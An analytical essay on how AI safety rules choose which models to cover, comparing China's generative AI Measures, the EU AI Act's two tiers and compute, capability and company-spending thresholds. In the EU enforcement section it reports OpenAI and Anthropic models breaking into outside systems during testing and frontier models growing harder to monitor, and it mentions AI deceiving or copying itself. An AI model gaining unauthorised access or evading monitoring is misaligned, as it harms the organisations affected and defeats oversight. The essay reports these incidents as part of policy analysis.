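China has applied safety rules without a compute threshold since 15 August 2023. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

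In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe two filings for generative AI products, one for the algorithm with the national internet regulator and one for the generative service with the regulator's provincial office.

The detailed tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, written to support the filing process. "Safety" in the standard includes political censorship, since eight of the 31 risks it lists are kinds of content that violate "core socialist values". The others are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine.

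| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
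| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Providers must update the question banks at least once a month, check their models for hidden backdoors, and reassess safety after important updates. A section on models that run on a user's own device requires a content filter and security updates.

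China's register of generative AI services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the internet regulator's notice of recent filings, put the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a separate local registration for products that directly use a model already on file. Three of the services added to the register in September and October run on mobile phones, so the rules reach small models.

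Regulators have also added more specialised rules. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported plans for measures for AI services that imitate human interaction, and the regulator's autumn 2026 notice included one such service. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement during the year, driven by labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

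The Chinese system can cover a phone assistant with a small model, but the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could train the most capable model in China and use it only in its own laboratory without filing under these rules. California's frontier law, by contrast, requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. The Measures also do not mention open-weight releases.

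The rules also barely cover the dangers that most concern supporters of frontier standards. Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. The earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for its possible use in writing malware or creating biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause, and its 31 risks do not include the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

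### Too weak for some models, too heavy for others

A standard that every developer can meet may be too weak for the most dangerous models. For example, the Chinese test requires only 20 questions in its question bank for some of the 31 risks. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of those 20. A model could fail all ten and still pass, because the standard allows 100 failures in total. If regulators added biological weapons to the list on the same terms, a model that always gave dangerous help with them could still pass.

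An average score may be reasonable for offensive remarks, where one failure usually does limited harm, but it makes little sense when one answer could contribute to mass deaths. Supporters of broad coverage can reply that the average score is a fault in the test and that regulators could set a separate, much stricter limit for weapons. But testing against that limit would still require scarce experts, and China alone has more than 1,200 filed services. A practical regulator would probably screen them all cheaply and send only the most worrying models to the experts.

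The opposite danger is that duties designed for the most capable models would drive out all other developers. Gebru and colleagues answered that many developers of general-purpose models are large companies with ample resources. That describes the best-known developers, but it doesn't help a university laboratory or small company without those resources. The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca spent less than $600 on it, so even a modest audit would have cost more than the model.

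China's experience suggests that broad duties need not stop new services from appearing. Its register gained 497 services in the first ten months of 2026. Beijing officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). But these figures cover only providers who completed the process, not those who gave up or never tried. The standard may also be less demanding in practice than its text implies. The Georgetown University centre that translated it considered it unclear how far regulators could enforce its stricter measures.

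A wide scope also gives the government more work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier developers are few enough to oversee without a large increase in state capacity, and that their practices are likely to become a benchmark for the industry. China's regulator has processed filings for more than a thousand services, but it has local offices throughout the country and long experience of controlling online content. Other governments might manage a simple register more easily than a Chinese-style assessment of every service. Smaller developers may copy frontier developers' cheap practices, such as publishing test results, but they have less reason to copy expensive ones that neither customers nor the law require.

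Both objections are weaker if the duties vary with the model, as the word "appropriate" in Article 28b allowed. Supporters of broad coverage can accept this and still insist that the developer of a small model should give the public some account of the model's data, tests and known faults.

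## The case for a common base with stricter duties at the top

Supporters of a common base want every developer of a foundation model to meet a few inexpensive duties, and developers of the most capable or most widely used models to meet stricter ones as well. Anderljung and colleagues allowed for this approach by recommending only some of their standards for foundation models generally.

Under such a scheme, businesses and regulators would get some information about every model, and scarce expert testers could concentrate on the few models most likely to need them. But someone has to decide which models belong in the upper tier. The base requirements also have to be cheap enough for small developers to meet but demanding enough to make a difference.

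### Four ways to choose the upper tier

*Drawing Lines*, Bommasani's November 2023 post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compared four possible bases for tiers: the developer's characteristics, the resources used to build the model, the model's test results and its impact on society. Several tiered schemes already existed, including deployment guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which had three tiers, and that autumn's US executive order, which had two.

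Bommasani rejected the developer's characteristics as a basis for assigning stricter duties. Startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built some of the world's most influential models, so a test based on the number of employees could miss them. The same test could impose heavy duties on a large company for which a narrow model was a small part of the business. The American frontier laws avoid some of these problems because they apply their financial tests only to companies that have already crossed a compute threshold.

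Compute is the most popular measure of resources. Bommasani acknowledged that people largely know how to measure it and that a developer can estimate it before training begins, which leaves time to prepare. But compute mainly predicts how well a language model does at its training task. Nobody had shown that it reliably predicts the results of risk tests, let alone a model's effect on society, which also depends on how the developer distributes the model.

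A single compute threshold also treats different kinds of model unevenly, because image generators need much less compute than language models. A threshold that covered only the top language models would miss Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had contributed to the spread of AI-generated pornography, and lowering the threshold enough to include it would also bring in many unremarkable language models. Bommasani would accept compute only in combination with other criteria.

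Test results could show what a model can do before it reaches the market. Bommasani helped design HELM, a well-known set of tests for foundation models, but thought such tests were not yet ready to be used in law.

That left demonstrated impact, the basis he preferred. His example was the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Foundation models are harder to measure this way because most people use them through other companies' products. A regulator could count the applications that depend on a model or add up those applications' users. Both counts are crude because they give the same weight to someone practising Spanish and someone managing investments.

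Nobody was keeping such counts in 2023. Bommasani suggested that companies registering a high-risk AI system in the EU's planned public database should also have to name the foundation models it used. This would also work for open-weight models, whose developers often can't tell who is using them. He compared it to scientific citations, which let anyone trace a paper's influence even when its author has given it away.

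Bommasani conceded that impact becomes visible only after a model has been on the market for a while, when the government can no longer influence how the developer builds it. This is a serious flaw for catastrophic risks, because one malicious user may be enough to turn a model into a weapon, even if few other people use it. Demonstrated impact works much better for discrimination or unreliable answers, where the damage grows with the number of people affected. A law that deals with both kinds of harm probably needs both kinds of measure, and Bommasani saw potential in mixed approaches.

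### Stanford's proposal

In December 2023, near the end of negotiations over the AI Act, Stanford CRFM proposed two tiers for the law. It offered them as a compromise between the negotiators' positions and said its own ideal would be different.

In the lower tier, any commercial or well-resourced provider would register its model in a public EU database and publish a report describing the model's data, compute, abilities, limitations and test results. The report would also list the foreseeable risks, what the provider had done about each, and why it had left any unaddressed. Students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups would be exempt.

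The centre informally estimated the extra cost of each of the report's 16 items. It rated 13 of them as minimal cost and the other three (data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations) as "some cost". These ratings assume that developers already collect most of the information for their own purposes. They also exclude lawyers' fees, which could be significant because a developer that reveals its data sources may be sued.

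Providers in the upper tier would do considerably more. They would attack their own models to find flaws and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They would also give approved independent auditors access to their models, protect the models from theft, build in safeguards against illegal content, and report harmful incidents. The centre couldn't confidently estimate the cost of these duties, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such a model.

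The AI Office would set the threshold for the upper tier and could change it quickly. The centre wanted to base the threshold on demonstrated impact, such as the number of paying customers, dependent applications or queries, with other measures as a fallback. But the centre proposed no figure, partly because companies disclosed little about how people used their models. Without a figure, nobody could check the proposal against existing companies, as Bommasani had urged governments to do before adopting any tiered scheme.

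### How the EU arrived at two levels

The European Parliament's Article 28b would have given all foundation models the same duties. By 1 December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM, the European Commission had proposed two tiers, and Spain, which was chairing the negotiations among EU governments, was also pushing for two. France, Germany and Italy resisted, favouring "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

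Businesses disagreed too. Mistral AI, a French developer of foundation models, complained about the burden of compliance, and other developers in the trade association DigitalEurope argued against two tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted requirements for foundation models. Many smaller companies build on other developers' models, so they have reason to want information about those models.

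Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, supported tiered rules because they would let competitors to the largest companies grow without heavy restrictions.

The negotiators reached a deal later that month. Like the Stanford proposal, the final Act has a base and an upper level, but it places models in the upper level mainly by capability, using compute as the first test. The Commission can also move a model to the upper level if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

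### The AI Act's two levels

The lower level covers general-purpose AI models. In its guidance, the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate text or speech, or create images or video from a written description. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes that much compute, so the lower level includes many models far from the frontier.

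The upper level, for systemic-risk models, normally starts above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the stricter duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

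| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
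| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

The documentation for the authorities covers the model's design, training process, data, compute and energy use. The provider hands it over only when the AI Office asks. Businesses that build on the model automatically receive a separate document describing the tasks the model is meant for, how to integrate it, and what kind of data it was trained on. A recruitment company therefore no longer has to build on a model it knows nothing about, which was one of Gebru and colleagues' complaints.

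To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must not charge for it. The provider must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. An open-weight release under a restrictive licence doesn't qualify. The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open-source models support research and that their openness already provides some transparency.

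The code of practice follows the same division. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the text that the European Union (2024) adopted, a provider without a systemic-risk model can join only the first two chapters, which concern the lower level. The third is for systemic-risk models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes some of the security measures in that chapter, including multi-factor authentication, strong controls on who can reach the model, and precautions against insiders.

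### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training summary and others that had ignored informal questions.

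The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a news agency report, described the Commission's requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission soon turned its attention to two systemic-risk providers. In July, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke into an outside platform during security testing, and Anthropic had said that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarised an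 October Euronews story, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reporting an AI Office investigation of both companies. Constantin added that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

In November the Commission was still gathering facts. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

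These incidents are evidence for an upper level that does not depend on demonstrated impact alone. A model with no customers can still break into another organisation's computers during a test, and counting its users would not reveal that risk.

They also raise the question of how much the Commission can check for itself. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would reveal such choices without dictating them.

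The AI Office has other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses to report the providers of models they use. The second channel could be especially useful for enforcing the common base of duties, because those businesses will notice if a model's documentation is missing or useless.

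### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that the changes do not suspend or defer the duties for either level of model. The main change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the system is part of a product such as a medical device.

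This delay indirectly affects the lower level, because the documentation is partly meant to help businesses meet their own duties under the Act. Many of the businesses with the heaviest duties now have at least another year before they must meet them.

The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that this also applies when one company in a corporate group makes the model and another makes the product. For these systems, the AI Office can carry out inspections and, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

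Another amendment, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken adequate technical precautions. The ban applies to systems, meaning finished products, and has no compute threshold, so it also covers a product built on a small image generator.

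### Is the EU's base a safety standard?

The EU's lower level is a safety standard only in the loose sense that documenting a model is a release practice. It includes none of the four standards that Anderljung and colleagues considered suitable for foundation models generally: risk assessment, external scrutiny, a deployment protocol and monitoring after release. A provider below the upper level can meet all its duties as a provider without checking whether its model gives useful instructions for making a weapon. If it finds out that the model does, these duties do not require it to hold the model back.

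The copyright policy protects authors and artists more than it protects public safety. The training summary may help outsiders look for bias or private information, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such disclosures leave out the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. For example, a reader might learn that a developer used web pages without learning how it decided which ones to remove.

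Compliance with even this modest duty has been poor. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several major developers were slow to comply and made vague disclosures. In August, Euractiv found that many had still published little or nothing. Some of these companies have ample resources, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the poor compliance.

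The documentation that providers give other businesses improves safety the most, because a hospital that knows a model's limitations, for example, can decide not to use it for certain tasks. Stanford's lower tier would also have required providers to publish their test results and explain any risk they had left unaddressed, neither of which the EU requires at its lower level.

Supporters can reply that the common base also helps the Commission enforce the stricter duties at the top. The Commission can demand a provider's records, check how much compute went into a model, and designate the model if it turns out to be unusually capable. This is an advantage over the American frontier laws, which don't give regulators this information about models below their threshold. The advantage would be larger if providers had to register every model, as the Parliament and Stanford proposed, because the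 Commission currently has to know that a model exists and have some reason to ask about it.

The open-source exemption weakens this defence further. Suppose a company releases an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the upper level. Unless the Commission designates the model, the company must provide only a copyright policy and a training summary, and need not keep technical documentation for the authorities. Yet nobody can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested extra rules for such releases. Independent researchers can examine an open model, but other people can also remove its safeguards.

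A different version of the common base could avoid these faults in the EU's. China already requires tests of every public generative AI service it covers, though the tests don't cover the most dangerous capabilities. The EU could keep its two levels and add a short test for warning signs to the lower level, perhaps with fewer exemptions for open-source models near the upper threshold. That would cost developers more than paperwork does, and some would probably object as Mistral did in 2023.

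### Two lines to defend

The EU's AI Act has two boundaries to define, where a frontier-only law would have one. The lower boundary separates general-purpose models from the rest. The figure of 10^23 FLOP is only a guide to it, because a model above that figure may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be versatile enough. For example, a model that generates protein sequences doesn't meet the Commission's usual test, however much compute it took to train, because its output isn't language, images or video. The Commission's guidance is also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

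Mistakes at the lower boundary do fairly little harm, since a developer either writes some unnecessary documents or fails to write some useful ones. A mistake at the upper boundary can mean that nobody has to test a dangerous model. Proposals to raise the threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore matter a great deal, because developers would no longer have testing, incident reporting and security duties for any model that dropped to the lower level. If the lower level included some testing, the exact position of the upper boundary would matter less.

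## Whether the frontier can be defined in a rule that lasts

A law that puts extra duties on the most capable models needs a way to identify them that keeps working as the technology changes. In 2023 Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, summarised a series of workshops on how to define such models. They pointed out that "frontier" could mean the models at the cutting edge, a group whose members change as the field advances, or every model above some level of risk, a group that keeps growing.

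The two groups overlap at first, but a model that can help plan a cyberattack while it leads the field can usually still do so two years later, when dozens of models have overtaken it. Toner and Fist favoured the moving definition for frontier rules because they mainly wanted governments to be able to follow unpredictable developments. They accepted that governments would also have to manage risks from other models, though perhaps under different rules.

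A definition also has to be workable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, advised legislators to consider when a developer can first know whether the definition covers it, how hard it is to measure the quantity the definition uses, and whether outsiders can check the result. Citing an earlier AI rule in New York, the report warned that a law may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether the law applies.

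### A fixed amount of training compute

By these standards, training compute is an attractive choice. It is measurable and known in advance, as Bommasani acknowledged in 2023, and the company running the data centre may be able to confirm it. With a high threshold, most small developers also need no separate exemption, because they can't afford that much computing.

Three models whose developers published the necessary figures show how the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D works in practice.

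| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Highest threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 |

GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 are above the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model but below its systemic-risk threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above both. None reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws. To reach that, Meta would have had to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 trillion tokens.

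DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The formula should count only those 37 billion. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the European threshold.

The low figure for DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that compute thresholds can miss frontier models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Bommasani and colleagues named R1 as one of eight noteworthy frontier models in March 2025. R1 was below 10^25 FLOP unless its additional training took twice as much compute as V3 itself. Two other models on the list were probably below that threshold too. Meta's Llama 3.3 had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach it. A rule based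 on compute alone would probably have missed three of the eight models.

One reason is that developers have found other ways to use computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, expected its training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI released its next leading model, o1, the same month. It improved mainly because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did better the longer it reasoned. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

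Training compute thresholds don't count inference compute, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. At two operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be considerably better, but the model's training compute is the same.

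A user can also run a model many times. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, and the user needs some way to recognise a correct answer. Recognising one is easy for some of the most worrying tasks, such as writing attack code, because the user can test whether the code gets into the target computer.

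Better algorithms also weaken the link. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using less than 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months. The estimate was uncertain, with a range of roughly five to 14 months for each halving, so the wait could be anything from 17 months to almost four years, and even four years is a short time for legislation.

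A fixed threshold can therefore be too narrow and too broad at the same time. It misses efficient models, and as chips get cheaper it also catches more models that are far behind the leading ones. The drafters of SB 1047 tried to fix these problems one at a time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This clause guarded against missing efficient models, but after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced it with a condition that the training must have cost more than $100 million. The final version therefore avoided catching cheap models but could still miss efficient ones.

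Measuring compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. If models keep learning after release, counting everything they do as training would soon put almost any popular model over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act resolves part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention artificial data or failed runs. Legislators can settle these questions, but each state might settle them differently.

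In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews this debate and finds that critics and defenders mostly agree on treating compute thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer attention. One of the most detailed defences, a study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes ways to define, measure and update the EU's threshold. According to Ansari, even that study leaves inference as an open problem.

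### How many models cross the line

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission said it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers far more models. Epoch AI had already counted 81 above that level in April 2024, and many developers have released models since. Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was one of the first, at several times that amount by Epoch AI's estimate.

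Other published counts look inconsistent with these. In April 2026, for example, some reports put the number of "notable" models above 10^25 FLOP at only 12. This is probably because Epoch AI reserves "notable" for models that stand out for a technical advance, wide use, frequent citation or historical importance, and its broader lists include many others. Counts also depend on how the compiler treats models whose developers disclose nothing. Leading American companies no longer publish parameter or token numbers, so outsiders must estimate compute from a model's performance, its price or the size of the company's data centres. A cautious compiler will leave many of those models out.

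Forecasters expected the number of models above given compute thresholds to rise steeply. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, the figure Maldonado cites. In a separate 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning gave 90 per cent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

These forecasts have a mixed record. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew about as expected, from two at the time of the deal to more than 30 within 18 months. SB 1047's supporters predicted less well what the next important models would look like, since so much of o1's capability came from reasoning. Epoch AI's projection for 2026 is hard to check because nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models are now above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with access to developers' records could check it easily.

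A threshold can be right even if the number of models above it keeps growing. If models above 10^25 FLOP are dangerous, a law should cover 200 of them once there are 200. The growth is a problem only if "frontier" is supposed to mean a handful of leaders, or if the regulator has only enough staff to examine ten models a year.

### Distance from the leader

A definition can avoid fixed numbers by comparing each model with the best ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a general-purpose model frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to
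recommend which companies outside experts should audit. It includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Including systems matters because software around a model, such as tools for browsing or running code, can make it much more capable.

Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scored 60 on these tests, and the best one now scores 80. A new model that scores 65 is at the frontier under either definition, and one that scores 55 isn't, regardless of how much compute went into them. A year from now the threshold will be 80, and the model that scored 65 will no longer be at the frontier.

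This definition adjusts without a new law, and it doesn't exempt an efficient model such as R1 just because it used little compute. It also fits the argument that new capabilities deserve the most attention because nobody has experience with them, and it is close to what most people mean by "frontier".

A model can leave the frontier category without becoming any safer. If the model that scored 65 could help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models overtake it. If its weights are open, its developer can't withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their proposal covers only models whose parameters the developer keeps private.

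They also admit that very few systems might qualify if progress slowed, and that the number could jump if it accelerated. A system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They acknowledge that companies find limits on compute, revenue or spending more predictable, which helps explain why regulators tend to use those instead.

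Developers would have serious trouble predicting whether the rule would cover a model, because they can't know the model's score until they have trained it, and by then a competitor may have raised the threshold. Someone also has to choose the tests, and companies would have an interest in that choice. The Forum's version compares a new model only with widely deployed ones, so a company's best unreleased model doesn't raise the threshold for anyone else.

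Legislators could get some of the benefits by measuring a model's distance from the frontier in compute. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number of models above fixed thresholds would keep rising. That steady number would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the rule would still miss capable models trained with less compute, and one very large training run could suddenly end coverage for many other models.

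### Tested capability

A regulator could instead test for the dangerous ability itself. If the concern is cyberattacks, for example, the rule could cover every model that breaks into a sufficiently well-defended test network. This approach most closely fits the purpose of frontier rules, and it would treat a small, efficient model the same as a large, inefficient one with the same ability.

The US government adopted a version of this approach on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National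 Security Agency designates these models after consulting other officials.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development qualified. If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had cancelled the signing of that draft in May after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The final order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

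Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable, from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government restored access to Anthropic's models on 1 July and approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 a week later.

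The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026) added in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview. In September the government released 132 pages of records after Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) considered the disclosure very partial.

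Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, described the result as a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, and the centre generally opposes the administration. But the criticism also comes from elsewhere in politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, had called the order an involuntary licensing regime in June.

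These events show that a threshold offers developers little certainty if officials can also intervene case by case. They are weaker evidence about capability thresholds than they seem. The government used export law to act against Anthropic's models weeks before the framework was ready, and it could have done the same if the order had contained a compute threshold.

The secrecy is more closely connected to the method. A government has good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability classified, since the questions might help attackers and a developer could train its model to fail them. But a developer without access to the test can't tell whether the rule covers its model, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the test evenly. The government could solve some of this by publishing the general standard and the reasons for each decision while keeping the test questions secret.

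Capability tests have other weaknesses. They cover only what someone thought to test, and the order's benchmark covers only cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. A test can also miss an ability if the testers use the wrong prompts or give the model too little time to reason. Since the results come after at least some of the training, they can't help decide who should take precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft.

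Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. The public now depends heavily on the largest companies to investigate their own models, so this could leave everyone knowing less. Independent testing would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide which models to test.

### The company instead of the model

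Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than classify individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

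Supporters of rules based on a company's spending argue that companies change more slowly than models. A developer can tell from its accounts whether it will spend $1 billion, and a legislator can understand that figure without following the latest training methods. The rules would cover a model like o1-mini because of who made it, whatever its size. In 2025, these supporters expected such rules to reach between five and ten American companies.

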